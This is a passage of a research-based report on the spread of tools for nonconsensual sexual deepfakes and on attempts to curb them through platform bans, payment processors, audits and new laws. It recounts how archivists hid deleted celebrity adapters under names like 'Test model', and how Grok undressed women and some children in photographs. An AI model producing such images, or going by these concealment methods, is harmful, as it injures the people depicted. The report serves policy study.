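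Wagner and Cetinic reached nearly the same total with a different method. Civitai's records include a "person of interest" flag for models that imitate a real individual, and 33,804 adapters, 15% of all those on the site, had it. After merging adapters of the same person and discarding unclear cases, Wagner and Cetinic counted 16,078 names. The agreement is reassuring, but both totals depend on honest labelling. Many uploaders disguised names by replacing letters with numbers, and some presumably left off the labels too.

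Some people on the "Celebrity" list were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags that mentioned Instagram, and one of them depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

At the time, Civitai's rules banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but allowed adapters that could make them. An uploader could stay within the rules by choosing harmless sample pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models and "nude" on only 0.2%, but these figures are weak evidence of what people did with the files at home. Some uploaders were more open in their descriptions. One wrote that an adapter of a pornographic actress was trained on explicit pictures and tended to produce explicit results.

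Civitai could enforce a rule on models when it chose to. It also banned realistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made to produce them. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse material.

Few people seem to have uploaded celebrity models for money. Users had tipped the makers of the 34,439 models a total of about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded the models. Half of these accounts had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975.

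### Paid requests

In autumn 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users who couldn't find the adapter they wanted publicly offer a reward for one. Rewards were in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per 1,000 units. Many of the first requests were for adapters depicting celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* also described at least one request for an adapter of a private person with no significant online presence.

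*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most asked for a LoRA adapter. A language model picked out the requests that seemed to concern real people, and a human annotator checked each one and confirmed 323. Of those, 289 concerned women and 31 concerned men.

Only 24 of the 323 requests counted as sexually explicit, but this is probably too low. The language model rejected explicit pictures, so Ghosh and colleagues gave it only the title and description of requests that contained them. It would have missed a request that identified a woman by her photograph alone. Whether a request is explicit also matters less for an adapter than for a finished picture, because someone can request an adapter with a harmless sample picture and then use it to make pornography.

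Rewards averaged $5.30 for ordinary requests of all kinds and $6.00 for explicit ones. Some people also arranged extra payments in the comments, so the true averages were higher. Even so, someone whose favourite adapter had disappeared could probably have paid a stranger a few dollars to make another.

In four cases, the requester claimed that the pictures were of themselves or their spouse. One made this claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody could check the claim, and the woman in the pictures had no way to confirm or deny it.

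Civitai banned bounties involving real people in August 2024, nine months before the wider ban, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. Civitai often knew which requests these were, or had at least been told by the requester, since it displayed a notice on pages that involved a real person's likeness. The notice allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use, even though a bounty is an offer of payment. It appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people, but on only 58% of the explicit ones.

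### Payment processors and new laws

In spring 2025, Civitai first responded to pressure from payment processors by stopping creators from earning money from models of real people and making those models harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Wagner and Cetinic noted at the time that every deepfake adapter was still available.

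This didn't save the site's card payments. On Monday 19 May, Civitai announced it would pause them from that Friday, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card* reported that the company had lost its processor.

The ban followed on 22 May. Civitai called it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" in its *Policy Update* (2025) and said the work had to be finished that week. The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, even if the picture was innocent. It also covered fan art of a film character if the character looked like the actor, such as Indiana Jones drawn to look like Harrison Ford.

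Civitai also blamed new laws, naming the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. But the Take It Down Act covers published images, not adapters, and gave websites another year to set up a removal process, so it can't explain why Civitai had to act within days. The payment companies' demand can explain the urgency, although they may have made it partly because of the laws.

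Civitai had banned bounties for the same kind of model in August 2024, but left many of those requests up. In May 2025 its income depended on compliance, and it deleted tens of thousands of models within about two months. This is only one company, and public criticism had also grown, but the difference is large enough to suggest that payment processors can get a site to enforce a rule when it has little other reason to.

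Payment processors also pressured Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models. In July, it "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported. People who left Civitai for Tensor.Art, its most similar rival, would have faced the same problem within weeks.

### How complete were the deletions?

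The figure of at least 50,000 deleted models comes from Wagner and Cetinic, who gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of them. Both research teams had counted about 34,000 a few months earlier, but the numbers are compatible. Users were adding almost 2,400 models tagged "Celebrity" a month by December 2024. At that rate the total would have reached about 46,000 by the day of the ban, and the ban also covered models without the tag.

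This suggests that Civitai removed most of the models it could identify, but it didn't remove everything. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that bounties for deepfakes, including explicit ones, were still on the site. An old request is less harmful than a working adapter, but 84% of all the bounties they collected had ended with an award, so the pages may have led visitors to finished work. It is unclear how many of the winning adapters anyone could still download.

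Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models of real people to return. Verification would be hard because a site would need proof from the person depicted rather than from the person who wants the model, such as the requester who claimed to be posting pictures of a wife.

### The archive on Hugging Face

Users had started saving models before Civitai announced the ban. Some began organising on Discord earlier in May, when the company indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. After the announcement, Civitai let the original uploaders access their own files for "a short period of time" before deletion, so those without a copy could still save one.

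By July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that could transfer models in batches. They gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not turn up the model of her.

The archivists built a separate website to make the files findable again. A user could enter a model's name, old Civitai address or file hash, and the website showed what the model was, with sample pictures and links to one or more mirrors on Hugging Face. 404 Media's reporter entered details from Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models. Hugging Face could have used the hashes in the same spreadsheet to look for exact copies among its own files.

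The archive's weakest point may have been its website. If the site had gone offline, the files on Hugging Face would have survived, but most people could not have told whom each "Test model" depicted. Although the archivists presumably had a backup of the index, casual users would still have had to find out where it had moved.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and its rules were open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that models of real people probably violated a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented. 404 Media found a ban on sexual content made without consent, but no explicit ban on models of real people. The archivists seem to have expected trouble, since they hid the names.

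Before the ban, Hugging Face hosted few models of this kind. In late 2024, Hawkins and colleagues searched by name and found 197 there, compared with almost 1,900 on Civitai. The increase to more than 5,000 partly reflects better detection, since a search by name would not have found an adapter called "Test model". But most of the increase must be real, because Civitai had just deleted these files. Hugging Face faced similar criticism over image tools in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

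### What 5,000 out of 50,000 means

About a tenth of the deleted models were publicly available again within two months. This is a minimum for how many survived, because the count covers only one host and one index on one date, while people were still uploading. It excludes copies on file-sharing services, in private groups or on users' own computers.

Private copies must be very common. The models on Hawkins and colleagues' "Celebrity" list had an average of 433 downloads each. Popular models pull that average up, and some people downloaded the same file twice, but even a model with a small fraction of that many downloads would have left copies on several computers. Nearly every model that Civitai deleted probably still exists on someone's computer.

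The 10% figure does not measure how many people use the models. A re-uploaded file may have had thousands of downloads or none, and no one seems to have added up the downloads of the 5,000. Use also did not necessarily fall by 90%. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, their collection could cover much more than a tenth of the former demand. The 100 most downloaded models on the "Celebrity" list made up only 0.3% of the list but received almost 10% of the downloads.

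The same selection would help less famous people. An archivist choosing models by hand would have had little reason to save an adapter of somebody with a few thousand followers, though the batch program may have saved it anyway. If the adapter disappeared from public view, a stranger browsing for new faces would no longer find it, but a former boyfriend or colleague who wanted pictures of that person could still train a replacement in an evening.

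The ban made models harder to find. Before it, a newcomer could search for a name on a well-known site with 12 to 13 million visitors a month, look at samples and download a model. Afterwards, they had to know that the archive existed. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily". That prediction was reasonable, but nobody has measured how many people gave up.

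The ban's effect on new models could last longer than its effect on old ones. Adapters are tied to their base models, and people keep moving to better base models. When Flux came out in August 2024, uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters in Hawkins and colleagues' Civitai sample depicted real people. An archive of files from before May 2025 will become much less useful as its users move to newer base models, unless people make and share new adapters.

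Civitai had made that sharing easy by offering a large audience, a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models and a working search page. Few people earned much money from the models, so attention was probably a large part of the reward, and a file called "Test model" attracts very little. Some makers may have stopped, and others may have moved to private groups where they are better known. To find out, someone would have to compare the number of new models appearing elsewhere since the ban with the old rate of almost 2,400 a month, but nobody seems to have counted them.

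### 4chan and Reddit after the ban

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measurement in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*. They collected 282,154 posts from a recurring 4chan thread about sexual deepfakes, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI images. The data run from 9 June to 21 November 2025. Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand, and the team used software to label the rest by what each post mentioned and what its writer was doing.

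About 12% of the 4chan posts mentioned something useful for making or sharing deepfakes. LoRA adapters were mentioned most often (13,834 times), followed by base models (10,009). Three-quarters of the requests for such things were for tools that would let people make images themselves.

These mentions rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the ban may have moved some sharing from Civitai to 4chan. This is plausible because the thread's users, like Civitai's users, mostly wanted celebrities and valued the same kind of file. But the data begin 18 days after the ban, so the study can't show that the ban made the thread busier.

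The timing doesn't fit especially well either. If people had moved because of the ban, the largest increase should have come in late May or June. A rise in July fits Tensor.Art's restrictions better. It could also have come from interest in a new tool, since Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, accounted for 13% of all mentions of models. And the data cover only 22 days of June, so a monthly total would have risen in July even at the same daily rate. But the missing days in June can't explain why mentions fell again after August.

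Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of the MrDeepFakes closure includes figures from before May 2025 and found an increase in requests on a different 4chan board. But Civitai's ban came less than three weeks after the closure, so it may have caused some of the increase they attributed to the closure and the new American law. The effects of three events so close together are almost impossible to separate with weekly counts.

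Medeiros and colleagues are more convincing on how people shared files after the ban. The 4chan thread contained 4,014 mentions of file-sharing services, which often keep files only briefly, compared with 1,730 of model-hosting sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. It also had 1,130 mentions of Telegram and 547 of Session, an encrypted messaging app that requires no phone number or email address. Long-standing members wrote 8% of the posts but a third of those about Session. Some said they used it for more extreme material, or because they thought the law didn't cover private groups.

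Sharing models this way takes more work than using Civitai did. When a link to a temporary host expires, somebody has to ask for the file and somebody else has to upload it again. Outsiders also have less to report. Hugging Face can delete a mirror once it has the address, but people who would want a file removed may never find out that it is in a private group.

Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests from newcomers for others to make pictures for them, of which only 62 received a reply with an image or a useful resource. The real number was probably higher, because people may have posted results without replying directly or sent them privately. The labelling software was also much less accurate at recognising what a writer was doing than at identifying the name of a tool. Even if the count is several times too low, asking a stranger was not a reliable way to get a deepfake.

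Learning to make one was more promising. Experienced users who gave instructions wrote only 1.3% of the posts, but other members often responded to them. Since almost everyone on 4chan is anonymous, Medeiros and colleagues could follow only 391 people who used a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in another role. Forty of the 71 had exchanged posts with an instructor before sharing their first image.

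Medeiros and colleagues conclude that instructors help turn newcomers into makers, and that disrupting them might reduce abuse. The numbers support this less strongly than they appear to, because anyone who posts often will eventually talk to everyone, including the instructors. The study would need to show that members who never made images had less contact with instructors. Some of the 71 may also have known how to make deepfakes before they arrived. Still, the thread gave beginners a place to ask about adapters and hardware, much as the MrDeepFakes forum had until it closed that May.

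On the Reddit forums, people mainly promoted commercial nudifiers. The 4chan thread's most popular model for making nudes was mentioned 1,049 times in that thread but only 18 times on Reddit. *It Takes a Forum* reported the same promotion and appears to be another version of this study. Customers of a nudifier don't handle adapters, so Civitai's ban would have made little difference to them.

Mentions of the most heavily promoted nudifier fell sharply in October 2025, after its operator changed the terms of service to allow it to end its rewards programme and take back credits users had earned by recruiting others. Most later mentions came from people complaining about lost credits, and some promoters moved to other services. Their promotion had depended on rewards that one company could cancel. Civitai's archivists had no such income to lose and kept uploading after the ban.

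## Image-editing models that need no special adapter

Civitai could delete 50,000 models of real people because each was a separate file made to depict one person. A general image editor needs no such file. The user uploads one photograph and types an instruction, such as "remove the background", and the model produces an altered version of the picture. Developers typically train these models on many examples, each containing an original picture, an instruction and the edited result. The user's photograph supplies the likeness, so the model's weights usually hold nothing about the person in it.

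In 2019, DeepNude also worked from one photograph, but it could only undress women. General editors could make many kinds of change but were worse at keeping a face the same. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* notes that general editors have recently improved at preserving a person's identity while making realistic changes. An editor that can change someone's clothes without altering their face can often remove the clothes too.

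Even if a website deletes every adapter of a woman and catches the re-uploaded copies, a stranger with one picture of her can still use an editor to make fake images of her. Adapters remain useful to people who want many pictures of a celebrity in new scenes, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate no longer has to find 20 pictures and train anything. To remove that ability, a host would have to remove the editor, which people also use to restore old family photographs, or control how people use it.

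### Seven of nine leading editors

In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published an audit of image-editing models on Hugging Face that need no special adapter. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the nine models behind the image-editing tools that Hugging Face ranked highest on 25 June. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word instruction to make her topless. Seven of the models did so.

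The researchers did not try to trick the models with indirect wording. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT block this kind of request.

Nine models and one instruction are too few to estimate a failure rate for image editors in general. But these were among the easiest editors to find on the site, and a person looking for a fake nude needs only one that works. It is unclear whether the other two models had safeguards or were bad at the task, and a different instruction might have worked on them.

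### Storing a model and running it

Hugging Face stores model weights for people to download. It also runs models through Spaces, which are small web applications. Users write the code for a Space, and visitors can try it in a browser without installing anything. The site had about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026.

A company that runs a model can add a filter, change the model or switch the tool off before the next request, as Google could with Colab. It can't do any of this to weights that people have downloaded.

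Switching off a Space can still stop casual users, because many people who would try a free web page don't own a computer that can run an image generator such as Mage-Flow.

An earlier dispute involved OctoML, a cloud computing company that ran image models for Civitai's users. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML added a content filter and then dropped Civitai as a customer after reports that people were making images that might count as child sexual abuse material. OctoML could stop the images from being made on its own computers, but Civitai was free to rent others and started looking for another provider.

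### Few Spaces had filters

To see how many Spaces had safeguards, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks. They had a language model read the code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture for sexual content, and none checked the user's instruction or uploaded photograph. Most of that 3% used a checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, which withholds explicit pictures and shows an error.

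The 3% figure probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. The 14 tasks went beyond photo editing, so some of these Spaces may have been unable to undress a real person. The language model also checked only each Space's own code for filters, so it would have missed any safeguard built into the image model, though the test of nine editors suggests such safeguards were uncommon. The researchers acknowledge that their automated methods may have misclassified some cases.

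### What people asked a decoy to do

The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise for sexual use. Visitors could submit a picture and an instruction, but the Spaces always returned an error message instead of generating an image. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, not counting duplicates. The researchers used a language model to sort the submissions and checked some of the results by hand.

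It classed 73% of the submissions as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 60% of all submissions) asked for a picture that undressed or otherwise sexualised the person in the uploaded image. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. About 50 submissions, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, concerned children.

Only 3.6% of the submissions involved a recognisable person. Civitai's most popular models of real people mostly depicted celebrities, which makes sense because an adapter attracts downloads only if many people want pictures of the same person. An editor works just as well when only one user wants the picture. But some of the people in the pictures submitted to the decoy may not have been real, since users could also upload AI-generated images and the researchers could not tell how many did.

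Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because a Space openly advertised for sexual images would attract more such requests. But the figure could be too high for ordinary editing Spaces. Anyone who wants a background removed can use ChatGPT or Gemini, while someone whose request those services have blocked may try one unfamiliar Space after another.

The error message may also have raised the figure. A visitor who got an error could reword the request and try again, which would count as another submission. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. One week of data from one site is enough to establish that many of the requests were abusive, but the percentage could be quite different elsewhere.

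### Is filtering technically impossible?

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent. The company reportedly told WIRED that it could not technically filter instructions or scan finished pictures across the whole platform. It also acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. Senator Maggie Hassan cited both statements in a letter to the company, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress.

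Users can put almost any code in a Space, so Hugging Face can't rely on finding the instruction and the picture in the same place each time. But Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, found that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a toolkit for building AI demos. Other programs can operate almost any Gradio application automatically.

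In August they built a prototype that finds Spaces capable of undressing the person in a photograph. Their method uses two checks. A classifier looks for sexual content in the edited picture, and a face-recognition model measures how closely the face matches the original. If s is the similarity between the two faces and t is the chosen threshold, the method flags a result when

the picture is sexual and s > t

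The second condition matters because a nude is an intimate image of the person in the photograph only if it still resembles them. The prototype found several Spaces that could produce such images, but its makers published no count or error rate.

Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that any threshold is arbitrary. A nudity detector can also miss a sexualised picture of a clothed person, and the face comparison doesn't work for tools that depict celebrities without an uploaded photograph. The owner of a Space might get round the test by recognising it, or by removing a filter after passing.

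Testing a Space in advance is different from filtering every request, so the prototype does not disprove what Hugging Face reportedly said, but it does make the claim less important. Hugging Face could test image-editing Spaces automatically and require owners to add a filter if their Space fails, without examining all 1.5 million Spaces. Deleting every Space that failed would be much more drastic, since it would presumably remove most of the leading editors.

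One suitable filter is NCII-Light-Guard, which seems to come from Hugging Face's own staff. This small language model reads an editing instruction and estimates the risk that it would produce NCII. It needs so little computing that almost any Space could use it. But it can't process the photograph, and its developers trained it mainly on English, whereas the decoy received requests in 33 languages.

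They also call the filter a minimal step that won't catch every attempt to get round it. Its use is optional, and its page showed only 28 downloads in a month. Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02* is a second version. The first version's page mentions new European rules but not the audit, so the filter may not have been a response to it.

In a letter dated 30 July, Hassan asked the company how many Spaces it had identified as able to make such images, how many it had removed, and whether it had ever tried to filter requests. She wanted answers by 20 August.

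The audit also drew attention in Europe, where lawmakers were about to ban undressing tools. The European Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred them to the Commission, the French media regulator and a police service that takes reports of illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

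No reply to Hassan or new platform-wide policy seems to have become public. In November, after Nvidia bought Hugging Face, Stokel-Walker (2026) was still questioning how the company applied its content policy. This time the article, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, was about language models with their safeguards removed.

### Face-swap apps in the Apple and Google stores

Phone users can make fake nudes with apps that look innocent. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and examined 420 results. They could test 155; most of the others had stopped working, had disappeared from the store or did not let users combine two pictures of their own.

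For each app, the researchers tried to put four AI-generated faces on four AI-generated nude bodies. The pictures showed a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Blocked some swaps | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Blocked all four swaps | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The 109 apps that allowed everything make up 70% of those tested, but only 26% of all 420 apps. They also do less than a general editor, because the user has to supply the nude picture. But the researchers did not try to get past any safeguards, so a more determined user might have succeeded with some of the other 46 apps.

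Of the 16 apps that blocked some swaps, eight blocked all but the one that used a picture of a dark-skinned person. One of these eight was Reface, the most popular app in the study, with more than 100 million Android installations. A filter that protects some victims and not others is a poor safeguard, though the test used only one picture of each kind and can't establish how large the difference is.

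In Apple's store, 80% of the tested apps allowed all four swaps, compared with 59% in Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain the gap, since Google requires generative AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple has no specific rule of this kind. The two stores also carry different apps, which may account for part of the gap. Even if Google's rule helps, it is badly enforced, because 41 apps in its store had no working safeguard.

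None of the store descriptions mentioned undressing people or making fake nudes, so reviewers can't find these apps by searching for suspicious words and have to test them, as the researchers did. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit pictures and then made the swap anyway. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to prevent this use, and that neither the developers nor Apple and Google were taking the necessary precautions.

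Apple and Google don't usually run the models in these apps, but they decide which apps most phone users can easily install. They could require a working filter without banning face swaps, and the 30 apps that blocked every attempt show that developers can comply.

### Grok and the control a closed model gives

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent this kind of abuse. In December 2025, X users discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would undress women in photographs posted there, and they continued to use it this way into January 2026. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have taken less than 16 hours to match the roughly 105,000 publicly posted fake nudes that Sensity counted from the Telegram bot after a year.

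AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* reports that most of the people in the pictures were women, but some were children. Grok was part of the network where the photographs already were, so users did not have to find a model or visit a disreputable website.

xAI ran the model, so it could change what everyone was able to do with it. It put the feature behind a paywall. But a paywall only limits access to people willing to pay, which is a strange way to deal with images that nobody should be making.

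Grok's filters appear to have changed again in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Grok had suddenly started blocking users' image edits, including harmless ones, and that some of these users were paying subscribers. By 1 May, some users said that explicit edits were working again in one part of the service, although filters still blocked edits in the chat. These reports come from users' complaints, so they are weak evidence of what xAI changed or why. If they are accurate, the company tightened its rules and partly relaxed them within days. Neither change would have affected people running an open-weight editor on their own computers.

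## Laws that ban undressing tools

Most of the bans so far were rules that companies set for themselves and could relax later. A law can bind every company in a country, but its effect depends on what it forbids. Some laws forbid publishing sexual deepfakes, and others forbid making them. The newest laws forbid supplying the tools for making them, and are the most likely to affect model files.

### Publishing an image: the US Take It Down Act

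The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a U.S. federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. The offence took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. It covers computer-made images, or "digital forgeries", if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

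The Act also requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). Hash matching can find identical copies, but if someone uses the same adapter to make a new picture of the same woman, she has to find and report that one separately.

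The Act does not ban making, supplying or keeping a tool. Someone who trains an adapter of a real woman and posts it online does not break the Act unless they also publish intimate pictures of her. Civitai and Hugging Face probably have to remove intimate sample pictures on request, since users upload them, but they can leave the adapter up. People who keep private copies of models do not break the Act unless they publish such images. A court that convicts someone of publishing them must order the person to forfeit any property used to commit the crime, which could include a computer with the models on it.

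In May 2026 the FTC used the removal duty against nudifiers anyway. It warned 12 companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images, and that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC stated in its template for the letters that this was not a formal finding. A court might reject the FTC's argument, since a nudifier that sends a picture only to the customer who ordered it may not be publishing anything. Even if a court accepts the argument, a company could comply by adding a complaint form and continue to offer its undressing tool.

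### Making an image or supplying the tool: UK law

Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill* records the start date. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody breaks this law but not the Take It Down Act, but the police are unlikely to find out. Requests on public forums leave more evidence, but most people who post them are anonymous.

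The government then proposed a clause to ban nudifiers, partly in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, as two ministers explained in a *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The clause became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) and took effect on 29 June. It is now an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the ban can cover a nudifier website, a program like DeepNude or a LoRA adapter.

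The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied for that use. Critics of GitHub's rule had pointed out that a developer could get round it by rewriting a tool's description. That should be harder under this test, because a court can also consider how the tool works and who uses it. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent.

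An adapter trained on explicit pictures of an actress would be fairly easy to prosecute. If the uploader's sample pictures show her clothed, prosecutors would have to prove the adapter's purpose another way. The offence probably doesn't cover a general image generator such as Stable Diffusion, because most people would not say its developers made it for this use.

Hosts have their own exemption, under which a company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know the file was such a generator and removes it promptly after finding out. Hugging Face would be liable for an adapter disguised as "Test model" only if it learned what the file was and didn't remove it promptly. Hosts don't have to search for such files to qualify, so enforcement against them will depend largely on reports. Keeping a copy of a nudifier remains legal.

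The same Act contains a stricter offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes the offence as targeting AI models "optimised" to create such material. The offence covers possession as well as making and supplying, and the maximum sentence is five years. Someone who received such a tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

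A ban on possessing undressing models gives people a reason to delete copies saved on their own computers, which websites can't remove. It can't guarantee that they will, but police who find such a model while searching a computer could charge the owner even if they found no images.

This offence was not yet in force in July 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary from May, gave 29 June as the start date for the whole Act, but the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this section as "prospective", with no date.

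### The European Union's ban

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, did not mention nudifiers. Governments and the European Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Grok users had flooded X with fake nudes about two months earlier, which probably helped prompt the bans. Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026).

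The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

A company or person who puts a system on the market breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material. They also break it if all of these are true:

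- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works
- producing it takes no "significant technical modification"
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards

This goes well beyond the UK offence, because it can apply to a general image editor not designed to undress people. Most of the editors in the AI Forensics audit undressed a woman after one plain instruction, and an editor that does so would have trouble passing.

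The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from its list of prohibited practices, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by publishing a model's weights. The regulation's introduction names possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output. It adds that safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them without significant technical modification. A filter that users can switch off by deleting a line of code would probably not be enough. If people get round the safeguards, the developer has to take only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, so it would not be expected to recall copies from other people's computers.

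How the ban applies to adapters may depend on what counts as a significant modification. Training a new adapter on pictures of a woman might count, but downloading a finished one and selecting it from a menu might not. In the second case, the developer of the base model could be responsible for what the combination produces. It is also unclear whether the ban covers the adapter's author, because it applies to AI systems and an adapter is only part of one. Someone who publishes a web page that runs the adapter is more clearly supplying a system.

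For similar reasons, a site that only stores weights probably does not break this ban, and neither does a person who keeps a copy. The ban also forbids "deployers" from using a system to make the banned material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man at home who makes a fake nude of his colleague would therefore be dealt with under national criminal law, if his country has a suitable offence.

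The table summarises who each law is likely to affect. Courts have yet to settle most of the uncertain cases.

| Law | In force | Host of open weights | Author of an adapter | Someone who keeps a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing: 19 May 2025. Removal duty: 19 May 2026 | Must remove pictures, not models | Only for publishing pictures | No |
| UK offences of creating or requesting images | 6 February 2026 | No | Only for making or requesting pictures | No, until they make a picture |
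| UK nudifier offence | 29 June 2026 | Only if it knows and fails to act promptly | Yes, if the purpose is clear | No |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Not in force in July 2026 | Only if it knows and fails to act promptly | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban | 2 December 2026 | Probably not | Uncertain | No |

### Seizures, lawsuits and withdrawals

American authorities have mostly acted against websites that publish images. TechSpot reported that the sites seized by the Justice Department in June 2026 carried "digitally forged" pictures. That wording is close to the Take It Down Act's term, which suggests that prosecutors relied on the act. According to Lane, the Manhattan seizures in September were based on a New York law against disseminating such images. In *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the Manhattan District Attorney's Office called them the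 largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites.

Taking a domain breaks every link and bookmark to a site, but the files may remain on a server in another country. The Manhattan office evidently expected some operators to return, since it promised to monitor the sites and stop them from moving to new domains.

Lawsuits have had some success against nudifiers. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifier websites. The following June, his office announced that ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. But people elsewhere can still use a site that blocks Californians to make fake nudes from Californians' photographs.

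Some sites have withdrawn from a country before anyone sued them. MrDeepFakes blocked British visitors in April 2024, days after the UK government announced plans to criminalise the making of sexual deepfakes and almost two years before the offence took effect. The block also made it harder for British women to check whether the site had videos of them. Civitai blocked British users in July 2025, citing the burden of the Online Safety Act, a broader law on harmful content.

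### Do these laws deter anyone?

A staff member of MrDeepFakes said that a ban would be a reason to quit. People who run a site have more to lose than those who visit it, and the site's decision to block British visitors suggests that its operators took the law seriously. But the statement came from one person and was about a hypothetical ban, and the site stayed open for another year after the block.

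Medeiros and colleagues studied forum posts from June to November 2025 and found that many users knew about the new laws but were unconcerned about them. They conclude that the laws had little impact.

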